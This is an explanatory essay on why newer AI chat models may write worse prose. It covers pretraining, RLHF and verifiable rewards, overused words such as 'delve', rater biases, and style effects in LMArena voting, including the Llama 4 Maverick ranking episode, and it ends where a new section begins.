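# Why newer AI chat models may write worse prose, and what their stock phrases have to do with it

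## How a chat model gets its style, and what "worse" could mean

A chat model is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies release new versions every few months, and each version has a recognisable style, including words and sentence structures it uses often and a typical density of prose. During 2025 and 2026, many readers came to think this style was getting worse, even as the same models became much better at programming and mathematics. Some blame the people who rate the models' answers, and others blame the rewards used in training. Part of the perceived decline may also come from readers having seen the same habits so often.

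In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected sentences written by recent Claude models. In one conversation, Claude Fable 5 wrote "So yes - calendar it." Claude Sonnet 5 told a user, "You've basically installed a horror movie soundtrack generator in your skull". In a programming session, Claude Opus 5 reported, "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". Programmers' tools mark a failing test in red, so this probably means that every new test failed on the old code, as it should. All three sentences are short for what they convey, so the reader has to work out some of the meaning.

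Fiction draws a different complaint, about metaphors that give a taste or a colour to something abstract. RealClearBooks' *Can AI Write Books?* (2025) recounts that in March 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a short story by an unreleased model in which Thursday is "that liminal day that tastes of almost-Friday". Such metaphors have since become a standing joke about AI prose.

The bluntest claim of a decline comes from Jared Friedman, an investor at Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. In the firm's *Requests for Startups*, Friedman wrote that models have "actually gotten worse at writing" as they got better at code and mathematics, and that current ones sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. Friedman gives no measurements and is inviting people to found a company that would fix the problem. Many users were already saying the same. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers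 in Poetry Now’* (2026) gathered a week of such complaints from the forum site Reddit in August 2026, several of them about "Claudish", the users' nickname for the dense, jargon-heavy English of that year's Claude models. The site exists to document AI's downsides, so this isn't a random sample of users, though the article also includes people who were content. Altman conceded a decline in one model, GPT-5.2, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026).

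For "The Human Skill That Eludes AI", an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 17 March 2026, Jasmine Sun talked to leaders of the field. According to the summary in RM Compare's *The Human Skill That Still Eludes AI* (2026), they openly acknowledged that they had not yet built a model that writes well in the fully human sense. This claim is about the current level of the prose, and it could be true even if every new model wrote a little better than the last. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, Sun (2026) reduces the explanation to three reasons: good writing is hard to evaluate and therefore hard to train, the companies have other priorities, and good writing needs experience of real life. The first two concern how companies train their models.

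### How training forms a style

Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict text. For each passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT, was "trained simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The result of this stage, called a base model, has hardly any style of its own. It continues a contract in legal English and a teenager's forum post in the teenager's style. People wrote the training text, but nobody rates the model's own writing at this stage, because training scores only the probabilities it assigns to words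 in existing text.

Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, usually starts with example answers. Staff or contractors write replies to sample requests, or select good replies from an existing model, and developers train the base model to predict those replies token by token. People judge the prose at this stage, at least by deciding which answers the model should imitate. The range of styles narrows a great deal, from everything on the internet to the voice of a helpful assistant. If the examples come from an older model, the new model can learn the older one's habits.

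Next the developers collect preference data. A rater, who may be a person or another model, sees two answers to the same request and records which is better. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. In the standard method, the gap *d* between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a rater would choose the higher-scoring one, by the formula 1 / (1 + e^−d). A gap of 1 means a 73% chance and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The chat model then writes large numbers of new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the chat model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

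In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, perhaps quickly, and a reward model learns from their choices. The reward model then scores new answers that no person has to read. If raters even slightly preferred answers with a certain flourish, the reward model can learn that preference and give every later answer with the flourish a slightly higher score.

How raters judge therefore matters. Sun spoke to a "Writing Evaluator" for Scale AI, a company that supplies such ratings, who was instructed to count exclamation marks as a measure of tone and to grade fan fiction for "factuality". Haste may do as much harm as bad instructions. In *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, Read suspects that models pile up sensory metaphors because they are an easy way to impress people who skim, and that tuning rewards this. Read offers this as a guess and notes that plausible folk explanations are common. There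 is better evidence for a more general effect, which is that models lose variety after RLHF and similar training, so their outputs start to sound alike. Gwern describes this in both text and images in *Generative AI mode collapse*. One would expect a loss of variety before a phrase becomes tiresome, although it does not determine which phrase will.

For mathematics and code, developers can train a model without raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the final number matches the known answer or the code passes its tests. If two solutions both end in the correct 42, but one explains each step in full sentences and the other is a string of private abbreviations, both get the same reward. Neither a human reader nor a stand-in for one judges the prose. Clark and colleagues write that such training rewards the right answer "but not necessarily"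 clarity.

Friedman claims that the rewards for code "actively flatten voice and style", which goes further than saying that they ignore style. A reward that ignores style could let the prose drift, but wouldn't explain why it became dense or robotic. One possible cause is a penalty for each token the model writes, which favors terse wording. Another is that habits suited to programming logs spread into conversation. Both explanations can be tested, and researchers have tested the first directly in an experiment.

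Companies repeat and mix these stages, use models for much of the rating, and publish few of the details. An outsider who notices an odd phrase in a finished model's writing usually cannot tell which stage it came from.

### What counts as a tic

A stylistic tic is a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model repeats with little regard to whether the context needs it. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research and of public complaints up to 1 October 2026, defines a tic in nearly the same way, as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A stock phrase is a tic with fixed or nearly fixed wording, such as "load-bearing" used as a metaphor. The looser tics that Wu and colleagues list include routine praise for the user's question, canned reassurance, closing summaries regardless of the answer's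 length, and formulaic contrasts.

A high count alone is therefore not enough to establish a tic. A manual on kidney disease has to repeat "dialysis", and an answer to someone in distress may well contain reassurance. Wu and colleagues ask for a comparison with human text written for a similar purpose and audience. Clark and colleagues, for example, compare models' programming sessions with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and the models' school essays with students' essays on the same assignments. They compare casual chat with film and television subtitles, which are a looser match because the dialogue is scripted and people seldom explain anything at length. The choice of human baseline, meaning the human writing used for comparison, can change the result as much as the choice of model.

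Even a well-matched count mixes good uses of a pattern with bad ones. Among the Chinese posts in the review, one writer mocks contrasts that insert a needless negation, and another replies in effect that ordinary people write such contrasts all the time. Both are right, since the same grammatical form can draw a real distinction or add empty emphasis. Wu and colleagues therefore propose measuring both the share of answers that contain the pattern and the share in which a human annotator finds at least one use unnecessary or out of place. If 300 of 1,000 answers contain a contrast and annotators object to it in 240, the figures are 30% and 24%. If they object in only 40, the second figure falls to 4%, which means the model uses contrasts just as often but mostly where they fit. Few studies report the second figure, because people have to read the answers to produce it.

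The more common measure is the overuse ratio, which is how often a model uses an expression divided by how often people use it in comparable text. If a phrase occurred 12 times per million words in human writing and 600 times per million in a model's, its overuse ratio would be 50. Someone who read 10,000 words a day from the model would see the phrase six times a day, often enough to notice it and joke about it. In the same amount of human writing, they would see it about once every eight days, too rarely to notice.

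The ratio doesn't measure how common a phrase is. If people use an expression once in 50 million words and a model uses it once in a million, the ratio is also 50, but someone who reads 10,000 words of the model's output a day would see it about once in a hundred days. The ratio also depends on the human text used for comparison. If that text came from a trade where people use the invented phrase 60 times per million words, the ratio would fall to 10 with no change in the model. Rare phrases also require a lot of human text. A sample of 100,000 words would contain the invented phrase 1.2 times on average. If its occurrences are independent, there is roughly a 30% chance that the sample wouldn't contain it at all, and then the ratio couldn't be calculated.

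### More tics, harder reading, lower quality

People who say that AI prose has got worse may mean that newer models have more tics, that their prose takes more effort to read, or that it is simply less good. These claims can come apart. An answer that opens with "Great question!" and closes with "I hope this helps" contains two tics and is no trouble to read. "Calendar it", used once, is no tic, but it may make a reader stop. A fine poem can be harder than either. (Some of the Reddit complaints concern made-up numbers, which is a failure of accuracy and belongs under none of the three.)

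The claim about tics is the easiest to check. A researcher needs to give older and newer models the same prompts, count the same expressions in their answers, and compare the counts with a matched sample of human writing. *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) reports a count by a company called Parse, which gave four versions of ChatGPT the same 1,500 prompts and found that answers containing "I'd" had become much more common. This is good evidence that ChatGPT's use of "I'd" has changed, but without a human baseline it doesn't show that ChatGPT now uses "I'd" more than people do, or more than the answers call for. A researcher who counts only the phrases that readers currently complain about will tend to find a rise, because readers no longer complain about the phrases that older models overused. Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidate patterns in one sample and testing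 them in another.

The best evidence that prose is harder to read comes from testing how long readers take and whether they can answer questions about the text afterwards. Complaints give only a hint, because nobody knows how many users had no trouble and therefore posted nothing. One Reddit user described a week of typing "PLEASE REWRITE YOUR SUMMARY IN A SIMPLER LANGUAGE", and another had to look up words that Claude used. Clark and colleagues measure difficulty indirectly by counting constructions that earlier experiments tied to slow or effortful reading, such as long distances between related words, or pairs of words that rarely occur together. This method scales to thousands of texts, but it assumes that what slows readers in laboratory sentences slows them about as much in a chat window. Whatever the measure, readability needs a score separate from success at the task. Wu and colleagues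 cite a user of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash who found its prose convoluted but still praised several of the technical jobs it had completed.

Quality can't be measured by counting, and a single opinion is weak evidence of it. When Altman posted the story about Thursday, one reader called it "insanely well written" and another called it some of the worst writing they had ever read. Sun describes better evidence from a 2023 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, who had literary agents, professors and writing students draw up 14 criteria for short stories in the manner of *The New Yorker*. One is that the story's turns are both surprising and appropriate. Sun reports that in a blind test, expert judges using these criteria largely agreed with one another and consistently scored the models' stories below those by human writers.

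After this study, it is hard to argue that quality is only a matter of taste. But the study can't show whether models have got worse, because it compared models with people at a single point in time, and all of those models are now old. To test for decline, the same judges would need to rate stories that older and newer models wrote from the same prompts, with the models' names removed. Each kind of writing would also need its own criteria, because subtext that improves a short story would make a bug report less clear. Even without the names, judges might recognise a model by a phrase they have seen every day for a year, and mark the story down because other stories overused it.

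## "Delve": how human feedback may teach a model favourite words

The best-documented favourite word of the early chat models is "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) tracks word frequencies in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Between 2020 and the spring of 2024, "delves" became nearly 70 times as common, rising from about 0.2 to 14 uses per million words. "Underscores" rose from 4.5 to 45 per million, and "intricate" from 6 to 44. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) estimates from the surplus of such words that researchers used a language model on at least 10% of the abstracts from 2024. The change in vocabulary was larger than the one during the Covid pandemic.

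A word can become more common for reasons other than chatbots, as "omicron" did. Juzek and Ward therefore went down the list of words whose use had increased most, skipping any with an obvious explanation, until they had 50. They then had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more frequent in the model's abstracts than in the originals.

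GPT-3.5 wrote "delves" 183 times per million words, about 570 times the PubMed average of 0.32 over all years. The word is ten times as common in abstracts from a large preprint server as in PubMed, so the ratio falls to 57 when those abstracts are the baseline. GPT-3.5 overused the word by either measure, but the degree of overuse depends heavily on which human writing it is compared with.

Juzek and Ward repeated the exercise with a newer model, GPT-4o mini, using the same summaries. "Delves" fell to 23 per million, an eighth of its earlier rate, but "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049 per million. Someone who counted only "delves" could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had stopped the model overusing such words. The researchers couldn't say whether OpenAI had intervened, raters had tired of "delves", or a difference in method accounted for part of the change.

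### Before and after post-training

The simplest explanation, that the model copies its training text, is probably wrong. Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts, and found most of them far rarer there than in ChatGPT's writing. This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it trained on, but only a strange selection of documents would raise "delves" to 183 per million. Other possible causes were the network's architecture, the way software splits text into tokens, the example answers in post-training, the request for scientific prose, and the raters.

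To narrow these down, the researchers used Llama 2, which Meta had released as a base model and a chat model with the same architecture. They gave each version the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites, and measured how unpredictable each text was under that version's probabilities. For the base model the two were almost equally unpredictable, at 1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. For the chat model the figures were 1.05 and 0.89. Post-training had made ChatGPT's kind of prose more predictable than human prose, which the shared architecture can't explain. But the measure covers whole abstracts, so features other than the 21 words may have affected it. The gap was also much smaller in Llama 3, where the chat version's figures were 1.174 for human abstracts and 1.165 for ChatGPT's.

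In a later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, the base model and the post-trained Instruct version, and had each continue them. "Underscore" and its inflected forms occurred 4 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 125 times in Instruct's. "Nuanced" had the largest proportional increase, from 0.6 to 51 per million, but the exact multiple means little because 0.6 per million in a sample of about two million words is roughly one occurrence. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one were also more frequent than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Some are accidents of the sample, such as "radar", which made the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct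 kept using the word.

Grammar changes in the same direction. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models the first 500 or so words of thousands of human texts in six genres, from academic articles to television scripts. They asked for 500 more words in the same style and compared the results with the human author's own continuation on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features.

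GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used clauses beginning with "that" as the subject of a sentence 2.6 times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction") 2.1 times as often. It joined pairs of phrases with "and" or a similar word 1.9 times as often, but used passives that leave out who did the thing only about half as often. The post-trained versions of Llama 3 also used participles and nominalisations more than people did. The base versions were much closer to the human rates, and a larger model was no closer than a smaller one.

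GPT-4o's favourite words in this test were literary. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues note that such words are unremarkable in fiction, but that GPT-4o also used them in genres where people seldom do. Base models have cruder oddities. For example, the smaller Llama base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one text.

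All these comparisons show that the change happens somewhere in post-training, but they don't isolate the effect of human feedback, because post-training also includes example answers and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that feedback is the most likely cause because nobody has shown that the other steps cause word overuse. That argument is weak because few people have looked. Evidence that raters actually like the words would be stronger.

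### Raters' taste in words

Juzek and Ward tested this twice. In the 2024 study, they had ChatGPT write two abstracts for each paper in a set, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. They then asked 201 people in India which abstract in each pair they preferred. Overall, the participants had no significant preference. In the pairs where one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, about 58% chose the other one. In the remaining pairs, participants chose the abstracts with the listed words slightly more often, but the difference was well within chance.

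The researchers suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT. They also blame their own method, because making a model use "surpasses" in an abstract that compares nothing will make the abstract worse.

For the 2025 study, the researchers had Llama 3.2 Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, without forcing particular words into them. They discarded every version that contained "delve" or another notorious AI word, then scored the rest by how much they used words that Instruct uses more than the base model does. For each of 30 abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of nearly equal length. AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so this time the researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. They excluded nearly half of the participants for failed attention checks, implausible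 speed or unfinished surveys, which left 4,039 choices between paired versions. Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but their main test treats the 4,039 choices as independent, although only about 210 people made them. A second analysis in the paper allows for differences between people and between abstracts, and gives the same 52.4%. Its reported z-value of 33.2 measures the distance from zero, which implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate is therefore about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, the figure that would mean no preference. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in eight, so the result is suggestive at best.

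The word "nuanced" may also have lowered the average. Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that "nuanced" stood out to readers as "delve" had. If so, the timing of such experiments is a serious problem. The people who rated answers for the first ChatGPT in 2022 had never heard a joke about "delve", and it would be hard to find participants now who haven't. Neither experiment shows that raters like "delve", because one excluded the word and people in the other tended to avoid it.

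### How a small preference could become a habit

Even if the 52.4% is real, it looks far too small to account for a word that becomes 30 times as common. The mathematics of RLHF removes much of this objection. Developers train the chat model to earn a high reward, but they subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Let *p₀(y)* be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, *p(y)* the probability after training, and *r(y)* the reward. Training then tries to make the average of this quantity, over the model's own answers, as large as possible:

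*r(y)* − β log( *p(y)* / *p₀(y)* )

The number β sets how strongly the penalty pulls the model back. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the average, and this is so only if the quantity above has the same value for every answer. Setting it equal for two answers A and B, and rearranging, gives

*p(A)* / *p(B)* = ( *p₀(A)* / *p₀(B)* ) × e^((*r(A)* − *r(B)*)/β)

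Training multiplies the odds of the preferred version by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. Under the formula that links rewards to raters' choices, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.6. If β is 0.02, they rise by a factor of about 120. These values of β are only illustrations, and real training may stop short of the optimum. Each pair in the experiment also differed in many words at once, so the effect of any single word would be smaller. But a preference too slight for any individual rater to notice can become conspicuous when the pull back to the starting model is weak.

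Meta trained Llama 3 with a related method, direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the chat model using the recorded choices, without a separate reward model. This method is designed to reach the same optimum, so the same arithmetic applies.

### A bias towards the familiar

None of this explains why raters would favour certain wording in the first place. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a general reason. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and are readier to believe it. Raters may therefore give typical text a little extra credit, whatever its merits. Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a text is by its probability under a base model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing. They write the reward as

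*r(y)* = *true quality of y* + α log *p₀(y)*

where α is the strength of the bias and the base model serves as the starting model. (A further term for noise depends only on the request, so it cancels when one compares two answers.) Suppose A and B are equally good. Their rewards then differ by α log( *p₀(A)* / *p₀(B)* ). Putting this into the exponent above turns the exponential into the ratio *p₀(A)* / *p₀(B)* raised to the power α/β, and multiplying by the ratio already in front gives

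*p(A)* / *p(B)* = ( *p₀(A)* / *p₀(B)* )^(1 + α/β)

Among equally good answers, training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. If the base model uses two equally good phrasings 60% and 40% of the time, their ratio is 1.5. When α/β is 4, the power is 5, so training raises the ratio to 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. The phrasings now appear about 88% and 12% of the time. With a large enough power, the second almost disappears, which is how a model can tell the same joke about coffee five times in a row.

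*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair respond to the same request and have equal marks for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α is 0.57 when typicality is measured with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. Moving the difference in typicality from one standard deviation below its average to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

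This is good evidence that the bias exists in these ratings, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity. Muddled text is often improbable, so part of α may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

The size of the estimate is harder to use. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but their derivation requires the log-probability of the entire answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer, but for 100 tokens the total is 100 times the average, so an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an α of 0.0057 in the formula. To get α/β = 4, as in the example, β would have to be about 0.0014 instead of 0.14. The estimate therefore doesn't establish how strong the sharpening is for a page of prose.

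Zhang and colleagues also found that creative writing becomes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse when a user asks for several answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. So the post-trained model can still produce much of the base model's range. This is consistent with the sharpening argument, but also with other causes of the narrowing.

### Why familiarity does not explain "delve"

On its face, a bias towards typical text should have removed "delve" from ChatGPT's vocabulary. Suppose a base model would write "this study explores" 97% of the time and "this study delves into" 3% of the time, and the two are equally good. If the bias raises both probabilities to the power of 5 and rescales them to add up to 1, the share of "delves" falls to about three in a hundred million.

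The prediction might still hold if a word that is rare overall is likely at particular points in a text. "Delve" is rare in English, but after certain openings it might be the most likely next word, and sharpening would make it more frequent there. This can only increase a word's frequency so much. A word that already follows 40% of such openings can rise to at most 100%, a 2.5-fold increase. For a rise of about 30-fold, like that of "underscore", the word would need to start at around 3% and still be more likely than every alternative. This is only a rough limit, because it treats each word choice separately, whereas the formula concerns entire answers. There may be places in a text where 3% is enough to make a word the most likely choice, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the increase.

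A test with simpler answers points the same way. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, normally eight times each. Many results look like sharpening towards the typical: 95% of the trees were "oak" and 95% of the tools were "hammer". But when Parikh asked the models to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity", which ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 different words they gave. The most popular answer was also the one most frequent in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. Word frequency isn't quite what Zhang and colleagues mean by typicality, since a base model's probabilities depend on the request, and "serendipity" may be a likelier reply to "pick a word" than its frequency suggests. Still, general familiarity doesn't seem to decide which answer is most popular.

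The typicality bias is therefore a good explanation of why models lose variety, but not of which unusual words they overuse. The overuse of "delve" seems to need a more specific cause, such as raters giving higher scores to words that sound scholarly. The exponential formula would amplify that preference in the same way.

### Dialect, haste and example answers

The best-known explanation for such a push is the raters' dialect. Alex Hern argued in *The Guardian* in 2024 that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that African workers who helped to train ChatGPT had passed the habit on. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked this against a large corpus of online news. The frequency of "delve into" stayed at around 1.5 to 1.7 uses per million words from 2018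 to 2022, then rose to 4.7 in 2023. The highest rates were in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was among them.

Juzek and Ward had also looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English and found no variety in which they were especially common. But that corpus has only about a million words for most varieties, so a word like "delve" would probably occur just once or twice in each, too rarely to compare countries. Ugwuanyi's evidence is stronger, but it comes from journalism, and Hern's claim was about business writing. Hern's claim also has some support from testimony. After the American investor Paul Graham wrote in 2024 that "delve" was a sign of ChatGPT, one of the people who objected replied that Nigerians had used most of these words in formal writing before AI. Ugwuanyi's larger complaint is that such remarks, including Hern's,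 treat African English as a defect. The claim about Nigeria in particular has little support, but a broader version, about the formal English that schools teach in many former colonies, remains possible.

Evidence from other languages weakens explanations based on English dialects. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) ranks the words that AI text overuses in each language. Words for emphasising, for importance and for care or rigour appear independently in several languages. Nigerian business English wouldn't obviously cause this pattern, unless models carry habits over from English, which they might.

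Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. The first is that raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have adopted early a change already under way in the language. The second is that raters who have to compare two unfamiliar texts quickly may take "intricate" or "underscores" as a sign of quality, and people who vote between models on public websites may do the same. This is close to Read's guess about sensory metaphors and readers who skim, and it could also explain the spread across languages. Haste seems a more plausible cause than dialect, but Juzek and Ward did not compare hurried raters with unhurried ones, or one region with another.

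Models may also pick up favourite words before any rater compares two answers. Parikh followed three openly documented training pipelines stage by stage. The models moved furthest towards other models' favourite answers in any single stage when they were trained on example answers, and later stages changed little. This counts against an explanation based on preference data alone, although Parikh studied one-word replies, which are very different from prose.

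The usual training stages may not be enough to explain at least one tic. *Not X, but When* (2026) counts a Mandarin form of "not X but Y" in 12 open models at different stages of training. Some had been trained on example answers, and two had been through preference training. Ten of the 12 used the form less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for humans and 2.4 to 8.7 for commercial models. Openly documented post-training evidently doesn't always produce this tic, so the cause may be something particular to the companies' data or methods. Habits can also build up over several stages. In the Olmo family of open models, Clark and colleagues found that several hard-to-read constructions became more frequent from the base model to the chat model, and again in the version trained to reason.

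## Llama 4 on LMArena: what users vote for in blind comparisons

Preferences come from the public as well as from paid raters. On LMArena, a website first called Chatbot Arena and now called Arena, a visitor types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer and only then learns which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which companies often quote when they launch a model.

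LMArena gives each model a strength score instead of counting wins, because a count would favour a model that met weak opponents. It sets the chance that A beats B to σ(strength of A − strength of B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*). Reward models use the same formula, but with one score per answer instead of one per model. The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them into points. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 400-point lead should win ten votes for every one it loses.

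### Two versions of Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The launch text, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score placed it second, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). But the experimental version wasn't the one people could download. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

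LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the controversy, in which the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, though nothing told readers that the freely available model might do worse. In a statement on 8 April, reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena promised to update its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

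Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can run a new test. Companies may still try several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, and Arena shares conversation data with them. A company can therefore let votes influence a model's style without misleading anyone, by releasing the variant that did best.

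The fall of 30 places may mean less than it seems to. The Decoder notes that neighbouring models often had nearly the same scores, and that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two versions may also have differed in more than manner. The case does show that a company could tune a model for voters and get a much higher rank than its ordinary release. But since voters preferred the tuned version, their votes don't show that it wrote worse.

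### Taking style out of the score

LMArena already had a tool for this problem. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind the site, had added a term for style to the formula:

chance that A beats B = σ( *strength of A* − *strength of B* + γ × *difference in style* )

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measures style by an answer's length in tokens and the number of headers, lists and bold passages it contains. For each feature *f*, the difference between answers A and B is (*f* of A − *f* of B) / (*f* of A + *f* of B), rescaled so that one standard deviation equals 1. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

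Each feature has its own γ, which the calculation estimates together with the models' strengths. It can do this because the same two models are compared many times, and the gap in length between their answers varies from one request to the next. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, the calculation attributes some of its success to length.

LMSYS estimated γ at 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of the time.

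Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, so the bracket in the formula equals 0.41. If A's answers are two standard deviations longer, length contributes 2 × 0.249, or about 0.50, which leaves a difference in strength of −0.09. At equal length A would win only 48% of the votes, so it ranks below B after the adjustment. In 2024, adjusting for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

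Style control moved the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth. That drop is small compared with the gap between second and 32nd, so the measured features probably account for only part of its success. Tone may account for some of the rest. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from the same month, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used an AI model to label the tone of answers on the site, then added tone and emoji count to the formula. The experimental Maverick dropped in the resulting ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

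Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This raw win rate may partly reflect better models being more cheerful, but positive tone kept a small advantage after the adjustment. The coefficient for emojis was about zero. The emojis that made Maverick's answers notorious may have won it few votes, fewer than the enthusiasm that came with them.

None of these measures counts stock phrases or idioms. If a model wrote "delve into" wherever it now writes "look at", its headers, lists and bold passages would stay the same and its length would hardly change. Any votes the phrase won or lost would affect the model's estimated strength, so a style-controlled ranking can still reward a stock phrase as if it were substance. LMSYS notes that the method could control for other features, such as words associated with refusals.

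### What voters rewarded in 2026

A newer study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. It added word variety, sentence length and three readability formulas to the usual features. It measured word variety as the share of different words in each run of 50 words, averaged over the answer.

When the formula included every feature, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more variety with 17% higher odds. Between otherwise equal models, that means winning about 53% and 54% of votes, respectively. RLHF can magnify small preferences like these.

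The variety measure looks at only 50 words at a time, so its result is weak evidence about tics. A model that uses "load-bearing" once in every answer doesn't lower its score, and technical terms can even raise it. The readability formulas barely predicted votes, so these data show little sign that voters voted against difficult prose. But two of the three formulas were designed for English, and none would detect an obscure metaphor made of short words.

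Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. In the site's own ranking of 27 July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked this impression against benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with a broad index of capability, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The differences could be due to chance, and GPT-5.3 wasn't among the 38 models compared. Still, they don't support the idea that the adjustment gives a truer measure of ability. A capable model may use clear headings because they help readers, and style control would then discount something useful.

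Votes for longer answers are ambiguous in the same way. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from one base model, and visitors to a website and a research conference voted between the assistants' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. An answer a seventh as long as the other often leaves something out, so these voters may have been rewarding completeness.

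The experiment then gave each agent the votes on its own assistant to train with. The agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised its assistant's median answer from 61 tokens to 508. With style control on, the assistant had trailed NVIDIA's own version by 207 points, and the gap shrank to 35. This is a rare case where we can directly see users' votes changing how a model writes. But another assistant's median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305, and that assistant stayed level with NVIDIA's version.

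### Where reward models depart from people

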